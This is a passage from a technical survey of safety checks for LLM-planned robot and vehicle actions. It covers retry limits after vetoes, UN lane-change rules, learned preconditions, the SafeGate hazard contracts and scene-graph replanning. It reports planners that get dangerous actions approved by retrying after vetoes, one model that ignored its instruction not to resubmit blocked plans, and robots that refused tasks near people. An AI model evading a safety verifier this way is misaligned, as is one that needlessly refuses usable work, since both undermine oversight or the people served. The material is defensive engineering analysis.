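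On the real arm, the four best planners each failed the same two tasks, in which a person's hand was near a knife. In most of these runs, the arm never attempted the task. This avoids harm, but a robot that does not operate near people is of little use in a home.

### The danger of retrying

A planner that can try again after a veto can also get a dangerous action approved by persistence. Suppose a verifier wrongly passes a false condition 2% of the time, and each check is independent. The probability that at least one of *n* checks passes is 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>:

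| Checks of the same false condition | Probability of at least one false pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 50 | 64% |

A controller that checks four times a second makes 50 checks in 12.5 seconds. Keeping the total risk at 2% over those 50 checks would require a false-pass rate of about 0.04% per check. A verifier's error rate per check is therefore of little use for judging total risk without a limit on the number of checks.

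If the verifier always gives the same answer to the same image and action, asking again leaves the risk at 2%. But a planner that rewrites its proposal after each veto may find a version that the verifier consistently misjudges. *HazardArena* (2026) tested a vision-language model as a safety layer for robots and found that the layer inherited the model's blind spots.

A small limit on retries has little downside. Suppose the verifier wrongly blocks a true condition 10% of the time. Three independent checks would all block it in one case in a thousand, while the risk of passing a false condition would rise to only 6%. Further retries would increase that risk with almost no benefit.

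Once the motorcycle has passed, the car should be able to change lanes. The controller can allow this by requiring new evidence after a veto, rather than just repeating the same check. If the radar showed a gap of 40 metres and now shows 66, the gap has clearly grown. If the reading has gone from 59 to 61 and the radar's typical error is 2 metres, the change may be noise. Requiring two independent checks in a row to succeed after a veto would also help.

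Under LEASH, the planner must look again after a veto and propose a materially different plan. It may not resubmit an unchanged one. But this rule is part of the planner's written instructions, and Zhu and colleagues report that Gemini 4 Argon sometimes ignored them. A program that stores blocked proposals and rejects repeats would enforce the rule more reliably.

A planner can also end up retrying a vetoed action by asking a person for permission. In the RoboRisk tests, a planner that asked always received the same reply, which gave permission but no new information. The reply could not override a gate. In a real system, a person's approval shouldn't override one either, unless that person has checked the condition that failed.

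### Replanning without end

Even if vetoes block every dangerous action, a robot can keep replanning forever. This happens when the planner repeats a blocked action, when two actions keep undoing each other, or when the condition cannot become true, as with the dirty lens in LLM-RCO.

If the planner has a fixed list of *N* possible actions, storing the blocked ones is enough to prevent endless retries. Each veto rules out one action until new evidence arrives, so after at most *N* vetoes either an action has passed or none is left. Arm movements have no such list, because a path shifted by one centimetre counts as new. The program therefore has to group similar paths, for example by whether they pass to the left of, to the right of or above an obstacle.

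Most systems limit the number of actions or choices. Aoyama and colleagues count a task as failed if it isn't finished within twice as many actions as a similar example plan contains. With GPT-4o-mini and no precondition check, about a quarter of the switching tasks failed this way. Christensen and colleagues allow only one choice of manoeuvre per alarm, which prevents loops but also stops the vessel from correcting a bad choice before the operator takes over.

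In a simulator, the episode ends when the robot reaches the replanning limit. A real robot still has to end up somewhere safe, so the limit has to leave enough time and space for the last fallback. If a car needs three seconds to pull onto the hard shoulder and will reach the end of the shoulder in eight, it can replan for at most five seconds. If a robot can prove that the blocked action will stay blocked, as in AKR's certified hold, it can stop replanning at once and report which condition is missing.

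## Writing conditions that are checkable and sound

An execution condition that is never true is sound but useless. A car with such a condition for lane changes can't cause harm by changing lanes, but it stays behind a stopped van. The condition "the left lane looks clear" can be checked from one camera image, but it is unsound because it can be true just before a fast car arrives from behind. A useful condition lies between these two, and making a condition sounder tends to require checking something that is harder to observe.

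Some designers put checkability first. Qiu and Schotten's conditions cannot include the gap behind the car, and HumanCLAW does not check backward steps.

### Repairing a lane-change condition

Suppose the car is driving at 20 metres per second in the right lane and is about to move left, while another car approaches from behind in the left lane at 30 metres per second. "The left lane looks clear" is true as long as nothing is beside the merging car, so the condition needs a minimum distance to the rear. That distance depends on how the driver behind responds. If that driver never brakes and the merging car keeps its speed, the faster car eventually closes any gap, so the condition has to assume some response.

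Assume that the driver reacts after 1 second and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. During the reaction, the gap shrinks by 10 metres. Braking takes another 2.5 seconds to remove the difference in speed, which averages 5 metres per second over that time, so the gap shrinks by a further 12.5 metres:

gap lost = Δ*v* × *t* + Δ*v*² / (2*b*) = 10 × 1 + 10² / (2 × 4) = 22.5 m

Here Δ*v* is the difference in speed, *t* the reaction time and *b* the deceleration. If the gap is exactly 22.5 metres at the start, the bumpers touch at the end, so the condition also needs some distance to spare. The table adds one clause at a time and keeps all the earlier ones:

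| Added clause | Gap required | What the car has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is beside the car | none | whether the space beside it is empty |
| The rear car can slow down in time | 22.5 m | the rear car's distance and speed |
| One second's travel (20 m) remains between the cars | 42.5 m | its own speed |
| The rear car may speed up at 2 m/s² until its driver reacts | 49.0 m | the rear car's acceleration |
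| The driver may take 2 seconds to react | 68.5 m | how attentive the driver is |
| A wet road may limit braking to 3 m/s² | 76.7 m | the grip under the rear car's tyres |
| No vehicle moves into the same gap from a third lane | – | what another driver intends |
| No motorcycle is hidden behind the rear car | – | what is in a space the sensors cannot reach |

A rear radar can supply the distance and speed, and several readings in a row give the acceleration. No sensor on the car can measure the reaction time of the driver behind before that driver has to react. The designers have to assume a value, and the condition is sound only for drivers who react at least that fast.

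A more cautious assumption also makes the condition less useful. If the vehicles in the left lane follow each other at two-second intervals, they are 60 metres apart. A car that needs 76.7 metres behind it will never find a gap in that traffic, so the condition again rules out every lane change.

### The assumptions in a real rule

UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically, contains a lane-change condition with all its assumptions written out. In the version that took effect in January 2023, the car should preferably not make an approaching vehicle brake at all. If traffic makes braking unavoidable, the approaching vehicle must not have to brake at more than 3.0 metres per second squared, and the gap between the two vehicles must never fall below the distance the automated car travels in one second.

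The assumed delay before the driver behind brakes is 0.4 or 1.4 seconds. The shorter value applies if the automated car has already been moving sideways for at least a second with the full width of the approaching vehicle in its sensors' view. Presumably the driver behind has had a second to notice the movement. The car cannot observe the driver's attention, so the rule relies on the sideways movement and the sensors' view, which the car can check. For the two cars in the example, the required gap is 40.7 metres with the shorter delay and 50.7 metres with the longer one.

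If the sensors detect nothing in the left lane, the car must still assume that a vehicle is approating just beyond the range of its rear sensors, travelling 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. On a motorway with a limit of 130 km/h, a car driving at 100 km/h therefore needs rear sensors with a range of 81 metres. If it has slowed to 36 km/h behind the stopped van, it needs a range of 221 metres. The original plan used slowing down to prepare for the lane change, but slowing down also makes the lane change's condition much harder to satisfy.

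The car has to judge from the indicators and movements of vehicles two lanes over whether they might enter the same gap. If its sensors cannot read the indicators, the condition is undecided and the car must generally assume the worst case, treating a vehicle approaching in the third lane as if it were already in the target lane.

The requirements are lower in an emergency. If the car must reach the hard shoulder because its driver is not responding, it may make others brake at up to 3.7 metres per second squared and leave only half a second's travel between the vehicles. If it has also signalled for three seconds and moved sideways in full view for one second, the assumed delay is zero. At the same two speeds, a gap of 23.5 metres is then enough. The lower requirements make sense because a veto is more dangerous when the alternative is stopping in a live lane.

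Germany objected to a cautious lane-change formula in a related regulation for assisted steering. According to its proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020) summarises, the formula required gaps that hardly ever occur in some traffic, and systems already on the road had performed safely without it. Germany wanted to let manufacturers supply their own formulas as long as they kept the safety principle.

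### Why the list of clauses never ends

The table could also include the rear car's brakes failing, its driver fainting, or a tyre bursting during the lane change. However many requirements a program lists, somebody can think of another. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called this the qualification problem. *Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1980) points out that a rowboat can carry people across a river only if it has oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Even then, the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

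McCarthy's own answer was *circumscription*, a formal way of jumping to conclusions. The program stores the rule "a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it" and assumes that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the known facts. If the known facts don't imply a leak, the program treats the boat as usable. Learning about a leak cancels that conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic new facts never invalidate a proof.

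Circumscription makes planning possible, but it does not guarantee that a condition is sound. McCarthy calls its results conjectures when a program applies them to real life rather than to puzzles. The program can act on a conjecture at once or look for more facts first, which is the same choice as between the optimistic and cautious rules for unknown preconditions. Estimating the probability of each obstacle does not solve the problem either. McCarthy argues that people settle on the normal case before they think of obstacles such as sea monsters, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to.

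Engineers can still write useful conditions if they narrow what the condition has to guarantee, for example by restricting where the action is allowed. Regulation 157's assumed approach speed of 160 km/h is too low for a German motorway without a speed limit, where a car may legally approach at 200 km/h. An amendment that GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) records as adopted limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the car can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles. This adds a condition, because the car must now verify that it is on such a road.

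Designers can also assume the worst case, as in the regulation's rule for the unseen car. This needs no additional sensor, but it blocks many actions that would have been safe. A third option is to limit the claim to named hazards. "This lane change will not cause a collision with a vehicle approaching from behind" is a much narrower claim than "this lane change is safe", and engineers can actually test it. But people may read the narrower claim as the broader one.

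### Who writes the conditions

Engineers wrote the lane-change rule, and anyone can read and dispute their numbers. But the rule took years to negotiate and is for one manoeuvre, while a household robot may need conditions for hundreds of actions. Rules written by hand also cover only the situations their writers thought of.

Language models can write conditions for any action in seconds. They can draw on common knowledge, such as that knives are sharp and that toddlers put things in their mouths, but they also omit conditions and do not reliably find the omissions. In a preliminary test in *Text2World* (2025), a language model checked action descriptions for errors, such as a robot unlocking a door without holding the key, and was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Newer models are more capable, but their conditions still need measuring. *Automating Domain Model Generation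 and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) therefore measures both how many planning problems a generated description solves and what share of the true preconditions it contains. The number of problems solved could be misleading on its own, because leaving out a precondition can make a problem easier to solve.

Programs can also learn conditions from successful runs. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) describes SAM learning, which keeps as a precondition every fact that was true each time the action worked. Suppose a robot has opened a door three times, always with the door unlocked, its hand empty and the light on. SAM keeps all three facts as preconditions. If the robot later opens the door in the dark, SAM no longer requires the light to be on.

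Plans made with such preconditions are guaranteed to work, provided the observations are complete and actions always have the same effects. However, the robot may find no plan even when one exists, as *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) notes. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) adds the opposite kind of model, which never rules out a workable plan but also permits plans that fail. With enough observations, both kinds converge on the true preconditions. Until then, nobody knows whether an action works in the situations where the two models disagree.

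For measured quantities, *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) describes a version that allows an action only within the range of combinations it has observed. Suppose three lane changes succeeded with these values:

| Run | Gap behind | Closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 m | 0 m/s |
| 2 | 60 m | 10 m/s |
| 3 | 80 m | 5 m/s |

The three runs form a triangle on a graph of gap against closing speed. A gap of 60 metres with a closing speed of 5 metres per second lies inside the triangle, so the program allows the lane change. The program blocks the lane change at 100 metres and 0 metres per second, even though that is safer, because the point lies outside the triangle. With two quantities, the method needs at least three independent runs. With fewer, it treats the action as unsafe and never allows it, which is sound but useless. An improved version needs only one run.

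In traffic, even the triangle would not be sound. A lane change with a gap of 15 metres may succeed because the driver behind happened to be paying attention, and the program would then record 15 metres as safe. A successful run does not prove that the condition is sufficient if anything outside the recorded facts affected the outcome.

### Safety contracts from a hazard library

With a library of known hazards, people write the conditions once and a language model selects the ones that apply. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which uses such a library to decide whether a household robot may accept a spoken or written command.

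Suppose a user tells the robot: "Bring the hot coffee to my daughter." A language model first looks for hazards at three levels. It considers the command alone, then adds the description of the room, then what the robot knows about the person. At each level it considers four kinds of harm:

- physical, such as a burn
- psychological, such as fright or loss of privacy
- operational, such as a cup too heavy for the gripper
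- consequential, such as a cup left where somebody will knock it over later

The resulting twelve-part analysis, the *hazard analysis matrix*, also lists missing facts, such as the daughter's age. The model has instructions not to assume harmless values for them.

Next, the program matches every hazard to a template in the library. Obi and colleagues wrote the first templates themselves, drawing on an international safety standard for personal care robots. Each template contains conditions that prevent the hazard, with gaps for the object and the person. A fixed set of rules then decides what happens to the command, and the first rule that applies wins:

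```
1. a severe hazard that nothing can prevent        -> reject
2. a severe hazard that may not be preventable     -> ask the user
3. a hazard without a template                     -> ask for a new template
4. a critical fact is missing                      -> ask the user
5. a critical hazard the model is unsure about     -> ask the user
6. none of the above                               -> authorise
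```

Under rule 4, the robot asks how old the daughter is. If the user says she is sixteen, the program repeats the analysis and may authorise the command.

The decision rules are fixed, but the language model supplies all their inputs: the hazards, their severity, whether anything can prevent them, and which facts are missing. If the model omits a hazard, rules 1 to 5 do not apply and rule 6 authorises the command. This is McCarthy's conjecture in practice, since the program treats the listed hazards as the only ones. Obi and colleagues' definition of safety has the same limit, because a command counts as safe if it leads to none of the *foreseeable* hazardous situations.

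For an authorised command, the program combines the matched templates into a *contract* with three kinds of condition. *Invariants* must hold in every state. *Guards* are execution conditions for a particular kind of action, and *abort conditions* halt the robot. For the coffee, a contract might look like this:

```
invariant:   the cup is sealed
guard:       before handing over: the robot is next to the daughter
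abort:       another person is within 0.5 metres of the robot
```

The planner receives the contract in ordinary language and writes a plan. Before the robot moves, a verifier calculates the state after each planned step and tests it against the contract. If *s*<sub>i</sub> is the state after action *i*, the plan passes if

- every invariant is true in every *s*<sub>i</sub>,
- every guard for action *i* is true in *s*<sub>i−1</sub>, and
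- no abort condition is true in any *s*<sub>i</sub>.

SafeGate checks plans with Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together. If "the robot follows this plan" and "the plan breaks the contract" cannot both be true, the plan satisfies the contract in the model of the room. If the planner fails to repair a faulty plan within a set number of attempts, SafeGate rejects the command.

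A monitor tests guards and abort conditions before each action, and invariants and abort conditions after it. It tests nothing during an action, so if a child runs up while the robot is carrying the coffee across the room, the monitor reacts only when the robot arrives. After a violation, the robot halts and the monitor blocks every later action. This prevents the planner from retrying until a check passes, but it also leaves the robot holding hot coffee next to the child.

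The contract may also contain conditions that the robot cannot check. The program compares every condition with a list of statements it can evaluate, such as "the cup is sealed", but only gives a warning if a condition is not on the list. Treating such a condition as undecided and asking the user would be safer.

### How SafeGate performed

Obi and colleagues tested the decision rules on 230 written commands in three groups: safe, unsafe and ambiguous. For the ambiguous ones, the right answer was to ask for more information. They compared SafeGate, which used GPT-4o, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on their own, and with two systems that apply written constraints, SELP and RoboGuard. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of commands:

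| System | Safe: authorised (of 83) | Unsafe: authorised (of 100) | Ambiguous: asked the user (of 46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-4o alone | 43 | 0 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 10 | 0 | 33 |
| SELP | 71 | 26 | cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 62 | 39 | cannot ask |

SafeGate authorised far more safe commands than GPT-4o alone and no unsafe ones, apparently because of its hazard analysis and library. The test included 100 unsafe commands, so the true rate of authorising them could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. The comparison with SELP is less informative, because SELP checks plans and assumes that the command is harmless.

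SafeGate appears weak on ambiguous commands. It asked about only 13 of the 46, while GPT-4o alone asked about 42. Obi and colleagues interpret this as SafeGate resolving some of the ambiguity by itself, but they do not report how many of the other 33 it authorised. A command to bring "the bottle" to somebody is harmless if the bottle contains water and dangerous if it contains bleach. Authorising it without asking is therefore risky, and the column for unsafe commands does not include this risk.

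The 30 simulated scenarios covered three situations, with ten scenarios each: harmless elements that together created a hazard, missing important information, and actions that were harmless in themselves but left a danger behind. SafeGate blocked all 30 commands. RoboGuard authorised 28, and SELP authorised all ten with missing information. However, every scenario was hazardous, so a program that rejected every command would have got the same score as SafeGate.

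These tests also barely cover the contracts. Testing on the 230 commands stopped at the decision to authorise, ask or reject. In the simulation, SafeGate authorised nothing, so it had no plan to verify and no robot to monitor. The only evidence for contracts comes from the tests on a physical robot. Obi and colleagues report that the invariants were useful there and that the system asked for new templates when it met unknown hazards, but they give no counts. A convincing test would run authorised plans with and without the monitor and introduce hazards during execution.

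### Comparing the scene with earlier ones

A robot can compare the current scene with scenes from earlier runs instead of relying on written conditions. In *Towards Failure-Resilient Lifelong Learning Agents through Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning*, Yu, Chae and colleagues (2026) built such a check for household tasks. They argue that handwritten preconditions fail when kitchens look different, whereas people can tell at a glance whether a drawer is blocked.

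Before each step of a plan, the program turns an image with depth information into a *scene graph*, which lists the relevant objects, their states and how they relate to each other, such as "mug near coffee machine". It then compares this graph with stored graphs for the same step:

similarity = average of (object match, relation match, connection match)

Each of the three values is 1 for a perfect match. The connection match compares how many relations each object has. In the main tests, the robot went ahead if the similarity to any stored graph was at least 0.85. Otherwise, GPT-4o judged whether the step could still work. If so, the program stored the new graph and ran the step. If not, GPT-4o explained the problem and wrote a new plan. For example, when a cup was already in the coffee machine, the new plan had the robot put down its mug and take the cup out first.

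Yu and colleagues tested the method on 100 published failure scenarios and 150 of their own. In 68 of the published ones, the problem was visible before the action. The main alternative, REFLECT-online, checks each step afterwards:

| Method | Visible beforehand (68) | Recognisable only afterwards (32) | New scenarios (150) | Mean time, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene graphs, before each step | 73.5% | 71.9% | 78.7% | 143 s |
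| REFLECT-online, after each step | 69.1% | 65.1% | 66.7% | 169 s |
| GPT-4o on images, before each step | 48.5% | 43.0% | 50.0% | 210 s |
| No replanning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 109 s |

On the published scenarios with a visible problem, the lead over REFLECT-online is only three scenarios. The lead of 18 on the new ones is more convincing, although Yu and colleagues designed those scenarios to test early detection. Checking beforehand also saved time because the robot did not have to undo a failed step.

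The scene graph detected 94% of failures, averaged over three thresholds. Without the relations between objects, the rate fell to 70%. When the researchers removed GPT-4o's explanation of the problem, task success dropped from 76% to 38%. In 30 real failure cases with a robot arm, GPT-4o recognised 77% from scene graphs and 57% from images. When it also received a list of the objects, it recognised 83% from scene graphs and 80% from images, which suggests that much of the scene graphs' advantage came from identifying the objects present. For five further tasks on a robot arm and a four-legged robot, the researchers gave examples but no success rates.

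A similarity score is easy to check, but it gives every difference the same weight, however dangerous it is. Suppose the scene contains ten objects, and the only change is that the frying pan is dirty. If "clean pan" and "dirty pan" match at 0.8, the object match is 0.98 and the overall similarity is 0.99, so the robot starts frying. Limiting the graph to relevant objects reduces this effect. In a small scene, however, a harmless change can lower the score too much. If a stored graph contains only a mug near a coffee machine, adding one apple next to the machine lowers the object match to 0.67 and the relation match to 0.5. The similarity is then at most 0.72, as low as when a cup blocks the machine, so the robot has to query GPT-4o.

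The stored scenes are also less trustworthy than Yu and colleagues suggest by calling them successful demonstrations. In the tests, the store started empty, and the program added a scene as soon as GPT-4o approved it, before the robot had carried out the step. If GPT-4o wrongly approves a scene once, the robot will pass similar scenes without consulting GPT-4o again. Storing the scene only after checking the result of the action would prevent this. Finally, the tests used failure scenarios, and Yu and colleagues do not report how often the method flagged a harmless scene.

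### A correct plan can still be unsafe

Even a perfect verifier can only check a plan against its written specification. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on robot arms that carry out long tasks. It concludes that a plan can satisfy its specification and still be unsafe in the physical world. For example, a plan may pass every check even though the robot's information is out of date, a cabinet door treated as accessible is jammed, or an object is too heavy for the chosen grip.

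A condition can also be satisfied for the wrong reason. A rule of the form "if A happens, B must hold" is true whenever A does not happen, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. The guard in the coffee contract applies before the robot hands over the cup. If the planner has the robot put the cup on the arm of the sofa instead, there is no handover, so the guard is satisfied and the daughter may still spill the coffee. A planner with more ways to reach a goal can more easily avoid the action that the condition is attached to.

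Adding rules does not necessarily help. Kim and colleagues describe how several sensible rules can conflict when a program translates them into logic, so that no plan satisfies them all. With too few rules, the planner finds a plan that follows them literally but not as the user intended.

This objection is correct, but it applies to every safeguard, including a language model that judges safety without written conditions. An explicit condition has the advantage that people can find its mistakes. An engineer who reads "before handing over" may notice that putting the cup down is missing. If a robot spills coffee, its log can show which condition passed and what values it used. Correcting the condition then protects every robot that uses it. When a language model approves an action, its stated reason may not be what determined the answer, and a new prompt that fixes one case may change others.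 A program also has to enforce the written rule, as with LEASH's ban on resubmitting blocked actions.

### Searching for counterexamples

To find out whether a condition is sound, testers can search for a state, within the stated assumptions, in which it holds and the action still causes harm. For the lane change, they might give a solver such as Z3 the following problem:

```
condition:   gap >= 42.5
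ranges:      closing speed     0 to 15 m/s
             reaction time     0.5 to 3 s
             braking           4 to 8 m/s²
harm:        closing speed × reaction time
             + closing speed² / (2 × braking) > gap
```

The solver might return a closing speed of 15 metres per second with a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 4. The gap then shrinks by 43.1 metres, so the cars collide. The fixed distance is right only for closing speeds up to about 10 metres per second, and engineers can repair it with a measurement, by calculating the required gap from the actual speed:

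required gap = Δ*v* × 1 + Δ*v*² / 8 + 20

Running the search again produces a different counterexample. At 15 metres per second, the formula requires a gap of 63.1 metres, but if the driver takes 3 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 73.1 metres. No measurement can fix this, so the engineers have to assume a slower driver. With 3 seconds in the formula instead of 1, the solver finds no counterexample, which proves that the condition is sound within these ranges. However, the condition now requires a gap of 62.5 metres at a closing speed of 10 metres per second. A search for harmless lane changes that the condition blocks finds one with a gap of 45 metres and a driver who reacts after 1 second.

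For most robot actions, no short formula describes the harm, so testers need a simulator. Random trials are inefficient because testers need about 3,000 harm-free cases where the condition holds to show with 95% confidence that harm occurs in fewer than one in a thousand such cases. They can find counterexamples faster by measuring how close each run came to an accident, for example by the smallest gap between the cars, and choosing the next starting situation to reduce that value. However, this search doesn't estimate how often counterexamples occur in ordinary traffic.

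A correction can also break something that worked before, so testers should repeat all earlier tests after each change. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) applies this standard to language models that correct faulty action descriptions. It compares their changes with the known correct ones and counts how many tests the result passes. A repair that fails a single test does not count as a solution, even if it matches most of the correct changes. The study leaves out one set of actions with deliberately misleading names, because it tests how well the models use names as clues. Engineers who let a model repair their conditions should therefore check that each name describes what the sensor measures.

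Solvers and simulators can't find hazards that their models omit. For example, no search will produce a burst tyre if nobody has programmed one into the simulator. Manufacturers can reduce this problem with track tests and records from real roads. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN rules governments approved in June 2026 require both. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, keep monitoring it after sale and equip every vehicle to record safety data. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafts relied less on fixed pass marks than on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. A manufacturer that uses execution conditions would have to state its assumptions about other drivers in that argument, and the recorded data could then show how often real drivers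 react more slowly than assumed.
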